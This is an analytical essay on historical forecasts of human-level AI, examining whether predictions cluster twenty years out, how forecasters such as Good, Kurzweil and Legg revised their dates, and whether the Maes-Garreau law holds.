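If failed predictions and all predictions have the same distribution of horizons, forecasters must have changed. Newer predictions must include a smaller share of long horizons than older ones, to make up for the long predictions that can't have failed yet. So the resemblance that Armstrong and Sotala noticed would, taken strictly, be evidence against a constant pattern.

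The comparison is only rough. It rests on fifteen predictions and a judgement by eye, and AI Impacts' direct comparison of older and newer statements gives a different answer. Armstrong himself noticed one difference: the failed group contained no very long horizons. He explained that nobody on the list gave a horizon above fifty years before the 1990s. Sceptics in the early decades tended to say that AI was impossible, which gave no date to plot. Later sceptics were more willing to say "in a century or two", which could be plotted. The early part of the record therefore leaves out many of the people who disagreed with the optimists.

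### The misread column

In May 2016, Grace (2016) reported in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the comparison between experts and non-experts was wrong. The public spreadsheet had no column that divided people into those two groups. It did record how each person had arrived at the prediction, with labels such as "causal model", "philosophical argument", "outside view" and "expert authority". Exactly 62 predictions had the label "expert authority" and 33 did not, which match the numbers of experts and non-experts in the 2012 paper.

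The label seems to have meant that the prediction rested on expert intuition alone. It covered experts who simply gave their opinion and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. An expert who supported a date with a model or an argument went into the other group. Grace found five people who appear in both groups because they made more than one prediction: Ray Kurzweil, the roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and the mathematician I. J. Good. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter counted as non-experts, while Brad Darrach, a journalist who wrote about AI for *Life* magazine, counted as an expert.

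Grace thought the labels were still some guide to expertise. She saw only about ten obviously doubtful entries among the 95, and people who appeared twice made up a little over 10 per cent of the data. But the analysis actually compared experts who gave no reasons, and non-experts who deferred to them, with everybody else. A similar spread of dates in those two groups is therefore weak evidence about whether experts know more. It may show that giving reasons doesn't change the date much. Kurzweil, for instance, predicts about the same year whether or not he mentions trends in computer hardware.

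Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction. A misunderstanding about what his codes for the data meant had led to a false conclusion in the paper. He was embarrassed by the mistake but pointed out that Grace could find it only because he and Armstrong had published the data. He also argued that the broader conclusion, that AI experts are poor at predicting dates, still stood, because experts disagree widely with each other, many past predictions have failed, and psychologists' research on expertise suggests that this skill is hard to acquire.

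That seems right, but none of those three points shows that experts do no better than journalists. The misread column was the only direct evidence for that claim. The main evidence against the career explanation of the twenty-year horizon came from the same comparison.

Grace's post includes a recount by Armstrong that uses four categories from AI Impacts: AGI researchers, other AI researchers, futurists, and everybody else. The table gives the percentages he reported. The last column, which is not from Armstrong, gives the group sizes that reproduce his percentages. Each is within one of the number AI Impacts reports for that category.

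| Group | 10 to 25 years away | More than 75 years away | Implied number of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 13 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 22 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 15 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 8 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 58 |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", and the 13 per cent among "others" works out to one prediction out of eight. Even so, the groups no longer look alike. Armstrong concluded that AGI researchers and futurists were optimistic and the "others" pessimistic, and that every group except the "others" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years away.

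His conclusion about AI researchers is doubtful. The recount uses a band of fifteen years, where the paper used ten, so more predictions should fall in it by chance. If predictions were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 5 to 75 years, 34 per cent would fall between 10 and 25. Leaving out predictions more than 75 years away, the band holds 7 of the 12 predictions by AGI researchers and 7 of the 12 by futurists (58 per cent each), but only 6 of the 17 by other AI researchers (35 per cent). So in this small sample the clump comes from AGI researchers and futurists, while the other AI researchers, whom most readers would picture on hearing "AI experts", show no clear preference for that distance.

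The recount also weakens the case against the career explanation, since outsiders, who have no career in the field to protect, mostly named far-off dates. But it included only eight outsiders, so it gives the explanation little support either. Futurists, many of whom aren't researchers, fit the pattern as well as AGI researchers do.

### The cleaned list

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a revised list, which has 65 predictions instead of 95. AI Impacts removed duplicates, statements that weren't about general AI, and entries that Wang and Potter seemed to have collected in a biased way. It also removed the results of large surveys. Armstrong's rules had counted a survey of dozens of researchers as a single prediction, with the same weight as one journalist's guess. Where one person had made several predictions within ten years, AI Impacts kept only one. It then added some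 predictions the original search had missed.

AI Impacts also coded the dates differently, taking up to two dates from each statement. The "minimum probable year" (minPY) is the earliest year by which the statement implies that AI is more likely than not to exist. The "maximum improbable year" (maxIY) is the latest year at which the statement implies that AI is still less likely than not to exist. Many statements supply only one.

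| Statement | minPY | maxIY |
|---|---|---|
| "AI will arrive in about 2045" | 2045 | 2045 |
| "AI will not be here by 2080" | none | 2080 |
| "AI will obviously exist before 3000" | 3000 | none |

The new coding avoids the halving that Armstrong's midpoint rule can cause. Under that rule, predictions of AI "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" can be dated fifty years apart, though the two speakers probably mean much the same thing. But the new coding can record dates that are too late. Someone who expects AI in 2040 but says only that it will exist by 2100 is recorded as predicting 2100. The dates are therefore upper limits on when people expected AI.

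The median year is 2037 by minPY and 2033 by maxIY, while Armstrong's method gives 2030 both before and after the cleaning. The means are much later, 2067 on both new measures, because a few extreme predictions pull them up. The median horizon by minPY is 30 years, which is outside the 15-to-25-year range, so the typical horizon in the list depends on how one reads the word "within".

### Did the horizon stay the same?

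The best evidence for a constant horizon in the cleaned list is the correlation between the year of a prediction and how many years away it places AI. This correlation should be zero if the horizon is constant and negative if forecasters share a fixed date, since later predictions would then have shorter horizons. AI Impacts found a correlation of 0.13, which is not distinguishable from zero with about sixty predictions.

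That is weak evidence for the constant horizon. AI Impacts points out that most of the predictions come from the last decade or two of the period, so the correlation can't reveal much about long-run trends. Correlations are also very sensitive to extreme values, and the list has some, including a prediction made in 2012 for the year 3012, which AI Impacts left out of its graph.

Such an entry could hide a clearly negative correlation, as a calculation with invented but plausible numbers shows. Suppose sixty forecasters share a fixed date on average, with horizons that scatter by about forty years and statement dates that scatter by about fifteen. The correlation between the two would be about −0.35. If one of the sixty, speaking in 2012, gives a horizon of a thousand years, the correlation rises to roughly zero. So if AI Impacts included the year 3012 in its calculation, a correlation near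 zero can't rule out a fixed date.

AI Impacts also compared predictions from before and after 2000. The share of people expecting AI within any given number of years never differed by more than about 15 percentage points between the two periods, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

The oldest predictions do look different, since all six from before 1980 had horizons shorter than the median of 30 years. If each prediction were equally likely to fall on either side of the median, the probability of all six falling below it would be 1/2⁶, or 1.6 per cent. But five of the six came from the small circle of scientists who founded the field, so the predictions weren't independent, and their shared optimism is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected forecasters would be. Still, the difference points against a constant horizon. Early forecasters expected AI within fewer years than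 later ones did, so the predicted date has moved later by more than one year per year.

### Who is on the list

Muehlhauser went through the 65 predictions in 2016 and sorted them by source. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent came from three clusters.

| Source of the prediction | Number |
|---|---|
| The earliest AI scientists, before 1971 | 5 |
| A close group of futurists that formed in the 1990s | 18 |
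| People whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012 | 23 |
| Others | 19 |

Muehlhauser gives the last number as 29, which would make the total 75. With 19, the total is 65 and the three clusters add up to 46, or 71 per cent, which matches his own estimate.

The futurists of the 1990s met on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4, where they discussed transhumanism, the idea that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. Those who didn't join were in regular contact with people who had. Kruel's interviewees were more varied, and included the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the historian Richard Carrier, the early AI scientist Nils Nilsson and Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind. But Kruel asked them all more or less the same questions within about two years, so Muehlhauser was tempted to treat the interviews, which make up more than a third of the list, as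 a single survey.

The selection also depended on who did the searching. MIRI, whose contractors compiled the list, had created the website LessWrong, where Kruel published most of the interviews. One of MIRI's founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, belonged to the 1990s group. Muehlhauser thinks that searchers with contacts in machine learning might have found quite different predictions. In his own reading he found several qualifying predictions that weren't on the list, and he often found that a secondary source had misreported the original. He advised against drawing strong conclusions from patterns in these data.

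The list has only three predictions from between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three estimate when computers will match the processing power of the human brain. Those years included the commercial boom in "expert systems", programs that reproduced a specialist's decisions in a narrow field. Muehlhauser believes that the excitement was mostly about such products, not human-level AI. Few experts seem to have discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after about 1973, partly because the early optimists had been so wrong. If he is right, the gap exists partly because experts made few predictions, not only because the search missed some, and for about twenty years most of the field was not saying that human-level AI was twenty years away.

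### Twenty years away "since the 1950s"

In a 2012 online discussion of Armstrong and Sotala's paper, one reader suggested a different explanation for the clump at twenty years. Experts since the 1970s might have been converging on a date before 2050, and the clump appeared because so many of the predictions were recent. Armstrong doubted this because forecasters rarely cited each other and he saw no sign of a consensus. The reader answered that people absorb one another's estimates without citing them. Muehlhauser likewise thinks that Moravec's and Kurzweil's well-known calculations from hardware trends may have influenced many experts.

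The reader's suggestion fits the arithmetic better than Armstrong allowed. Anyone who predicts 2030 in any year from 2005 to 2014 gives a horizon of 16 to 25 years. The median of Armstrong's dates was 2030, and 23 predictions from 2011 and 2012 came from Kruel's interviews alone. If the predictors had all believed in a fixed date of about 2030, a list compiled in 2012 would have shown the same clump without anyone having postponed their date.

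In the cleaned list, the trend differs between groups. Futurists' median predicted date was 2031 in statements made before 2000 and 2030 in later ones, so it barely changed. AI researchers' median moved from 1988 to 2051. The search covered statements from 1950 to about 2012, so this 63-year shift took at most about 62 years, and the typical horizon must have grown. Neither trend is secure, because the medians come from eight early and six later predictions by futurists, and seven and sixteen by AI researchers. But when a list mixes a group whose predicted date stays fixed with one whose date moves later by more than a year per year, the overall figures can look like a steady retreat of one year per year. Muehlhauser thought he saw the median forecast retreat at about that rate in a graph that combined these predictions with surveys.

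The count therefore doesn't fully support the claim that experts have placed AI 15 to 25 years away since the 1950s. A few founders of the field gave horizons of thirty years or less in the 1950s and 1960s, as did many futurists and AGI researchers around 2010. Three predictions fall between the two periods, and the people who made predictions in the first period are mostly not the same as those in the second. The list can't show whether any of them kept moving their predicted date, partly because AI Impacts, for good statistical reasons, deleted repeat predictions that the same person made within ten years.

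## Forecasters who moved their dates and forecasters who kept them, 1950 to 2012

Few early forecasters gave a date for human-level AI more than once. The best record of repeated forecasts comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who broke German codes with Alan Turing in the Second World War. He gave dates for advanced AI four times between 1958 and 1970.

### Good's four forecasts

Good made the first forecast in a lecture at IBM on 17 December 1958, which the company published in June 1959 as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. Good guessed that a "really useful" artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between thirteen and thirty years, provided that somebody built one within a hundred years. Good thought that condition was "odds on" to be met.

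In 1962 Good guessed 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. By then he was forecasting a series of steps in which people would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, scale it up to that of a baby and then a baby Newton, educate it, and ask it to design something better. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in all intellectual activities, and thought it "more probable than not" that people would build one within the twentieth century. In a fourth paper, *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he expected the machine within a few decades, and Muehlhauser found a more specific date in the text, "c. 1994 ± 10".

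| When Good wrote | Predicted date | Horizon in years |
|---|---|---|
| December 1958 | 1978 (range 1972 to 1988) | 20 |
| 1962 | 1978 | 16 |
| May 1964, published 1965 | More likely than not by 2000 | Up to 36 |
| 1970 | 1994 (range 1984 to 2004) | 24 |

Good's horizon varied. He kept the same date for the first few years, so his horizon shrank from twenty years to sixteen. Over the next eight years he moved the date sixteen years later, a slope of 2. The slope over the whole period was about 1.4. Yet the three horizons with a definite date, 20, 16 and 24 years, average twenty, so anyone who looked only at the horizons could take Good for a perfect example of the joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away.

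The 1965 statement gives only a latest date, so it is not necessarily another postponement. A catalogue that recorded it as a prediction of 2000 would show Good's date moving twenty-two years later and then six years earlier. The 1958 guess already implied the 1965 statement. If "odds on" meant a 60 per cent chance within a hundred years, and the factor of one and a half is treated as one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, the chance of an artificial brain by the end of 2000 is about 58 per cent. On the same assumptions, Good's overall median in 1958 was about 1988, ten years later than the date usually credited to him, because 40 per cent of the probability lay beyond the hundred years.

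Another sentence in the 1965 article is better evidence that Good had changed his mind. He expected that by about 1980 the achievements of people working closely with computers would encourage "large grants for further development" of the machine. He would not have written that if he still expected the intelligence explosion in 1978. He drafted the article in April 1963 and amended it in May 1964, so he had probably given up the 1978 date within two years of publishing it.

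The passage of time doesn't explain the change. With the same reading of the 1958 range, eleven and a half years without an artificial brain would justify moving the date by only about one year, because Good had thought one unlikely that early. A change in the event he was predicting doesn't explain much either. Good believed there would be only a "very short transition period" between the first useful machine and a great many excellent ones, and thought that a machine of ordinary human ability could probably reach ultraintelligence at double the cost.

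Good's cost estimates did change. In 1958 he thought a good enough machine might cost $100 million. By 1965 he estimated that simulating every neuron in a brain would cost about $100 billion, at ten dollars each, and doubted that anyone would spend much more than £100 million before seeing the machine work. He hoped for a cheaper design, but the gap between the price and the likely budget may be why he chose a later date. This is an inference from the figures, since Good didn't explain the revision in these passages.

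### The founders' dates in their original wording

Other early forecasts are harder to track over time, and several of them weren't really forecasts of human-level AI. Turing made the oldest of the well-known predictions, and he made it once. Turing (1950) believed that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator, after five minutes of questions, would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine. He specified a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits, some 6,000 times that of the machine then running at Manchester. Fooling three interrogators in ten for five minutes is much easier than doing all the intellectual work people can do, so listing "Turing, 2000" among dates for human-level AI misstates his prediction.

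Herbert Simon's famous 1960 prediction that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do" also seems less extreme in context. Muehlhauser checked the original and found that Simon was describing how people and machines would divide the work. Simon was predicting what machines would be technically able to do by 1980, but he still expected plenty of jobs for people. He thought people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs that need flexible handling of rough surroundings, in some kinds of problem solving and in face-to-face services. He also expected people to do somewhat less of an organisation's daily work and somewhat more of the upkeep of the system that performs it.

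In his 1957 talk, Simon predicted that machines would handle the full range of problems the human mind had been applied to "in a visible future". He gave dates only for narrower predictions, including that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, thirty years after that deadline. In 1990 Ray Kurzweil had also given chess ten years, and he was right with three years to spare. Simon and Kurzweil gave the same horizon for the same event thirty-three years apart, so a repeated horizon can simply mean that the earlier forecaster was wrong and the later one was right.

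Marvin Minsky, who helped found the field, left two reliable statements. In 1961, aged 33, he said, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." In 1967 he was convinced that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence "within a generation". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that means 1992 to 1997. The 1961 statement contains "may" and gives no year, so nobody can calculate whether his forecast moved between the two, or how far.

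The most quoted Minsky forecast is one he denied making. In *Life* magazine in 1970, Brad Darrach reported him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in "from three to eight years". Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time and later called the quotation "made up". There are good reasons to believe him. Bert Raphael, who spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its direct quotes were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also called Turing "Ronald" and imagined the robot Shakey roaming the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. If the quotation were genuine, Minsky would have brought his date forward by about twenty years in only three. But the denial doesn't establish what he believed in 1970, and his recollection that he shared John McCarthy's caution dates from decades later.

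McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI project in 1963, widened his forecast. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that the project's founding goal was to build a fully intelligent machine in a decade. In 1977 a reporter quoted McCarthy as saying that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that it would take "five to 500 years". A 1978 article attributed the same range to him for domestic robots, and by 1981 Minsky was quoting it as "four to 400".

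The forecast date depends heavily on which midpoint of that range is used. The ordinary midpoint of five and 500 is about 252 years, which gives a date around 2229. The geometric midpoint is 50 years, which gives 2027. Even using the earlier date, the forecast moved 54 years in the 14 years from 1963, a slope of almost 4. But we know the 1963 goal through Moravec, and a laboratory's goal is not the same as its founder's median forecast.

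McCarthy's joke about Einsteins describes a field that is missing an idea. Until someone finds that idea, a forecaster can honestly keep giving the same range. But such a forecast can hardly fail, since McCarthy's 1977 range, for example, would be wrong only if AI arrived before 1982 or after 2477.

### Dates taken from trends in computing power

Some forecasters estimate the computing power of the human brain, measure that of today's computers, and use the growth trend to work out when computers will match the brain. If the brain has B units of power, today's computer has C, and computers double in power every d years, the wait is d × log₂(B/C). *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) classifies Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as a non-causal model, meaning that it extends a pattern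 without explaining what drives it.

Suppose the brain is a thousand times more powerful than today's computers, and computing power doubles every eighteen months. A thousandfold gap is about ten doublings, so computers will match the brain in about fifteen years. Ten years later, if the trend has held, computers are about a hundred times faster, the gap is tenfold, and the remaining wait is about five years. Both calculations give the same year. Forecasters who use this method therefore keep the same date as long as the trend holds and they don't change their estimate of the brain's power.

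The date does move if one of the inputs changes. Good wrote in 1965 that each neuron in the cortex had thousands of synapses, the junctions through which neurons connect, but added that a speaker at a recent meeting had put the number at 300,000. Going from 3,000 to 300,000 multiplies the computing power needed by a hundred and delays the date by ten years at the same rate of doubling. A slower rate also delays the date. Gordon Moore first observed a doubling every year and revised it to every two years a decade later, which would turn a wait of twenty years into forty. Each of these changes delays the date only once, while a slope of 1 would require a new delay every year.

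Moravec is a good test case because he repeated his calculation. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he expected computers to match the brain's power by 2010 in a $10 million supercomputer and by 2030 in a $1,000 personal computer. In a 1998 article, he expected cheap machines to reach it in the 2020s. His date for cheap machines therefore stayed the same or moved slightly earlier, even though he had raised his estimate of the brain's power tenfold. Computers had also been improving faster. His forecast appears to have slipped by ten years or more only if the 1988 date for supercomputers is compared with the 1998 date for cheap machines.

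So Moravec didn't move his date later, at least between those two statements. David Waltz, the other forecaster who used this method between 1971 and 1992, appears only once in the 2012 catalogue, so we can't tell from it whether he moved his date.

The method is weak because it predicts when the hardware will be fast enough but leaves out the software. By 2002, the fastest supercomputers had passed Moravec's 1988 estimate of the brain's computing power, ten trillion operations a second, but none had human-level intelligence. A forecaster in that position can add years for software, raise the estimate for the brain, or require that the machines be cheap. Each choice moves the date back by an amount that the hardware trend can't be used to calculate, so the date is stable mainly while it is still far away.

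### Kurzweil and Legg

Kurzweil is the best-known forecaster to have kept a date. By his own account he first gave 2029 in 1999, the year of his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and he also used it in his bet with Mitch Kapor. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a critical book chapter about Kurzweil and his circle, confirms that he has repeatedly named 2029 as the year by which AI will be able to do everything any human can do. He puts the Singularity, when people merge with vastly greater machine intelligence, in 2045. Because he has kept the 2029 date, its slope is 0, and the horizon has shrunk from thirty years in 1999 to three in December 2026.

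Moore's law is a key part of Kurzweil's argument, which would explain some of the steadiness of his forecasts. He treats computing, biological evolution and the whole history of technology as examples of one accelerating trend, and a few years of good or bad results in AI hardly change a trend that long.

A forecaster might also keep a date because he is ignoring the evidence, and Kurzweil's assessment of his own record gives some reason to worry. In 2010 he put his accuracy at 86 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers score the predictions in his 1999 book, and found the predictions surprisingly good but his self-assessment very inaccurate. Someone who counts too many past predictions as successes will see less need to revise the remaining ones. In 2009 Kurzweil claimed that by 2024 technology could return him to a biological age of forty. When 2024 came without such technology,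 he told an audience that by 2029 medical progress would give people back a year of life for every year that passed.

Shane Legg's forecast is more informative because it came with a probability curve. At the end of 2011, a little over a year after co-founding DeepMind, Legg wrote on his blog that he was once again leaving his prediction for human-level AGI unchanged. He described it as a log-normal distribution, a bell curve stretched towards later dates, with a mode (the most likely year) of 2025 and a mean of 2028. The median, which he didn't state, falls at about 2027.

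Legg's curve allowed him to keep his date for years without any encouraging news. By the end of 2023, twelve years without human-level AI would have moved his median only two years, from 2027 to 2029. A forecaster who assumed a steady hazard would have moved it by twelve years. Keeping the date was not a sign of stubbornness, because Legg gave AI so little chance of arriving in the early years that its absence barely counted against his forecast. Kurzweil's forecasts show the same slope, but only Legg gave enough detail for anyone to check it.

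### How common was revision?

I. J. Good, a forecaster of the 1960s, postponed his date for human-level AI by more than a year for each year that passed. Ray Kurzweil kept his for decades, and that one well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that the date always recedes.

These cases can't show which kind of forecaster was more common. Minsky and Simon made statements too vague to compare, Turing gave one date, and people who gave a series of dates are unusual. Those who repeat a forecast often do so because they are known for it, so the record favours people with a striking date that stays the same. Those who quietly lose confidence tend to stop giving dates, so the record looks as if they never changed their minds.

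The predicted date can also appear to move later because the forecasters change. In 1993, a year before the last date Good had predicted, the science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge cited him as a forerunner and predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The deadline appeared to move from 1994 to 2023, although Vinge hadn't postponed a forecast of his own.

Changes in the early sceptics' forecasts are almost impossible to track. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much thinking of military significance on their own before 1980. He allowed five years to develop close cooperation between people and computers and fifteen years to use it, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were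 "a long way in the future", if they ever came. He gave no year, so nobody can calculate whether he later moved closer to Minsky's view or further from it.

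## Do people predict AI within their own lifetimes?

The Maes-Garreau law began as an observation about a few people who hoped to copy their minds into computers. Researchers who later tested it on predictions of human-level AI found almost no connection between forecasters' ages and how many years away they thought it was, and surveys since then have found little evidence of one.

### Maes's talk and Kelly's chart

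Maes gave her 1993 talk, "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", at the Ars Electronica festival in Linz, Austria. She didn't write it up or keep the data. The surviving account is a summary by her colleague, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, in his book *Flesh and Machines*, which Kelly quotes on The Technium. According to Brooks, Maes found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted mind copying, and plotted their predicted dates along with the years they would turn seventy. The years "matched up for each of them".

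That result would be striking if the forecasters' ages varied widely, but the summary doesn't give their ages, their number, or how close a date had to be to count as a match. If they were all between 45 and 55 and all said "about twenty years", they would be between 65 and 75 on the predicted date, within five years of their seventieth birthdays, even if none of them had thought about dying.

In 2007, Kelly tried to replace the lost data. With a researcher's help, he collected all the predictions of the Singularity he could find and charted them against the forecasters' birthdates. Half of the forecasters expected the Singularity before they died, assuming they lived to 100. Kelly took this as support, but under his law "most" favourable predictions should fall within the forecaster's lifetime, and only half did, even with such a generous lifespan.

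The dates on the chart are also doubtful. In an online discussion, a reader who knew the views of several people on the chart pointed out that it showed Bostrom predicting the Singularity in 2004. Bostrom had spread his probability across the 21st century and beyond. The chart also left out Turing and Good.

Kelly also noted that most baby boomers, born around 1950, should be dead by 2040, which was both the average predicted date for the Singularity and the year people expected China's economy to overtake America's. But 2040 is far from the end of life for a forecaster born in 1980, who will turn sixty that year. It is also hard to see why anyone would hope to live just long enough to watch China overtake the United States. Kelly's other explanation, that people can't picture the world after their own deaths, could account for the China prediction, but it also implies that younger forecasters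 should give later dates.

Whether a prediction fits can depend on the assumed lifespan. Kurzweil was born in 1948, so he will be 81 in 2029, his date for human-level AI, and 97 in 2045, his date for the Singularity. The first date fits the strong claim almost perfectly if he expects to live to about 80, but it is eleven years too late if one assumes, like Maes, a lifespan of 70. The second falls within his lifetime only if one assumes, like Kelly, that he will live to 100.

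### What a test by age has to show

A 45-year-old who predicts human-level AI in twenty years expects it at age 65. If they expect to live to 80, their prediction satisfies the weak claim, that the date falls before the forecaster's death, whether they got the number from a careful model or from the fusion joke. A 65-year-old with the same life expectancy who gives the same answer fails it, because they would be 85. The number of predictions that fall within the forecaster's lifetime therefore depends mostly on how old the forecasters were.

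A better test plots the horizon against the forecaster's age. Under the strong claim, that the date falls just before death, the slope is −1, because the horizon equals the forecaster's remaining years. The slope is 0 if everybody gives the same horizon, but also if everybody forecasting in a given year names the same date, so this graph can't distinguish a constant horizon from a shared fixed date.

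The weak claim sets a ceiling on the horizon, and that ceiling drops by one year for each year of age. Young forecasters would rarely reach it, while older ones would often have to shorten their horizons to stay below it. The claim doesn't imply a particular slope for horizon against age.

When Sotala plotted the published predictions in 2012, he found that younger forecasters were more likely to expect AI within their lifetimes. This is the pattern we would expect if people ignored their own ages when making predictions. For example, if people were equally likely to choose any horizon from one year to sixty, and lived to eighty, thirty-year-olds would place AI before their deaths 82 per cent of the time, and sixty-year-olds only 32 per cent. If people instead chose dates they could live to see, the share would stay high at every age.

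### Tests on the published predictions

Sotala made the first count from the catalogue of 95 predictions, and Armstrong reported it in *AI timeline predictions*. Sotala assumed that everybody lives to eighty, or to their current age if they were already older. Of 65 usable predictions, 31 fell within the forecaster's lifetime and 34 did not. The count is biased against the Maes-Garreau law, because when Sotala didn't know a forecaster's age, he included the prediction only if it was so distant that the forecaster would obviously be dead by then.

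For the 37 people whose ages he knew, he then took each person's earliest prediction and calculated the number of years between the predicted date and that person's expected year of death.

| When the forecaster expected AI | Number of forecasters |
|---|---|
| More than 20 years before expected death | 6 |
| 11 to 20 years before | 3 |
| 6 to 10 years before | 6 |
| Within 5 years of expected death, either side | 6 |
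| 6 to 10 years after | 2 |
| 11 to 20 years after | 4 |
| More than 20 years after | 10 |

Only six of the 37 predicted dates (16 per cent) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, and even that overstates the support for the law. Three of those six came after the expected death and two in the same year, so only one person expected AI in the last few years before the year they expected to die. The best evidence for the law is the six forecasters whose dates fell 6 to 10 years before their expected death. If they expected to die before eighty, their dates would be close to the end of their lives. But using Maes's figure of seventy would only raise the number within five years of death from six to about eight.

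In the later paper, Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's lifespan for 55 predictions. Twelve of the predicted dates (22 per cent) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, before or after. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the evidence did not support the Maes-Garreau law.

They didn't calculate how many matches to expect by chance. Suppose forecasters are equally likely to be 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 years old, and so have 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10 years left to live. Suppose also that, whatever their age, they are equally likely to predict AI in 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 years. The prediction then matches the forecaster's remaining years in five of the 25 combinations, or 20 per cent. Real ages and predictions are less regular, but 22 per cent is roughly what one would see if age made no difference.

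Armstrong had noticed one possible exception in his blog post, a very weak tendency for fifty-year-olds to predict AI just within their lifetimes. That could also be due to chance, because a fifty-year-old with a lifespan of eighty has thirty years left, and people of all ages commonly predict AI in thirty years.

AI Impacts used a simpler method that needs no assumption about lifespans. It calculated the correlation between forecasters' ages and how many years away they predicted AI to be, using its cleaned list of 65 predictions. The correlation was −0.017, so older forecasters expected AI sooner, but only by a negligible amount.

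With 65 predictions, however, chance alone can easily shift a correlation by 0.25 in either direction. If the strong claim were true of everyone, ages varied by about fifteen years, and other influences made horizons vary by about forty, the correlation would be about −0.35, which is unlikely given the data. If each extra year of age shortened the horizon by only six months, the correlation would be about −0.18, which is consistent with the data. The forecast for the year 3012 could also distort the correlation, if AI Impacts included it.

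The career explanation for the twenty-year horizon also implies that older forecasters will give shorter horizons, so the near-zero correlation counts against it too, at least as an account of most public forecasts.

### If the law is about escaping death

A defender of the law can reply that these tests use predictions of the wrong event. Maes's forecasters predicted mind copying and Kelly's the Singularity, either of which might save a forecaster's life. For that reason, AI Impacts thinks it plausible that the law holds for some technologies but not for human-level AI.

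This defence is limited, because Maes's colleagues expected superhuman AI to deliver mind copying almost at once. Any wish to be saved by mind copying should therefore have affected their predicted dates for both. The defence works better for the many forecasters in the catalogue who had no such hope, and whose predictions would hide the pattern in the others. Checking this would require running the test by age on the futurists alone, and the catalogue has too few of them to give a clear answer.

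In another online discussion of Kelly's essay, a reader said that several people at the Singularity Institute had looked for correlations with age and had found that the young didn't seem to predict a later Singularity. The reader gave no data, so this report is about as reliable as the account of Maes's talk, and it suggests the opposite.

People who work on preserving the dead should be especially prone to this kind of wishful thinking. Biostasis is the long-term preservation of a person, usually by deep cooling or with chemical fixatives, in the hope that future technology can revive them. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 22 people who work in the field. Most thought that preserving and reviving a whole mammal was decades away, and that doing the same for a human would take even longer, if it ever happened.

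The practitioners also estimated when a major regulator would first approve a biostasis procedure based on indirect measures of how well it preserves the brain. Eight were unsure, five expected approval before 2060, seven expected it after that and two expected it never to happen. Somebody aged forty in 2025 would turn eighty in 2065, so many of these dates are too late to benefit the people who gave them.

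That is weaker evidence against wishful dating than it seems. McKenzie and colleagues didn't compare answers by age, and regulatory approval is a different event from revival. More importantly, biostasis is meant to let people wait, so someone who expects to be preserved for a century can hope for revival without needing it to become possible before they die.

### Age and hope in surveys

Surveys allow a cleaner test, because everyone answers the same question at about the same time. In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, how long researchers had worked in the field had no significant effect on their forecasts for machines that outperform people at every task. Time in the field is only a rough guide to age, but the survey collected 1,714 forecasts for this question, far more than any catalogue of published statements. Because the answers were anonymous,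 the result is weak evidence about whether researchers protect their reputations in public. It is better evidence about whether the wish to live long enough to see AI influences forecasts, since that wish could affect anonymous answers just as easily.

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) had already tested both age and hope in *Forecasting AI Progress*, using a regression to explain the horizons of 289 AI researchers surveyed mostly in late 2019. They used years since a researcher's undergraduate degree as a proxy for age and found that it had no significant effect after controlling for the other factors.

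The strong claim implies a large effect. With a lifespan of eighty, a researcher who finished a degree five years ago, at about 27, has 53 years left, while one who finished 25 years ago, at about 47, has 33. The older researcher's horizon should therefore be 38 per cent shorter. Zhang and colleagues detected a larger difference, 57 per cent, between people who answered differently worded versions of the question. They might have missed an age effect if most of their respondents were of similar ages, but one as large as the strong Maes-Garreau law implies should have been hard to miss.

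The same regression tests for wishful thinking in the way AI Impacts had suggested on its page about the law, by checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner. Respondents gave probabilities for five outcomes, which Zhang and colleagues scored from −2 (extremely bad, such as human extinction) to +2 (extremely good) and averaged using each person's probabilities as weights.

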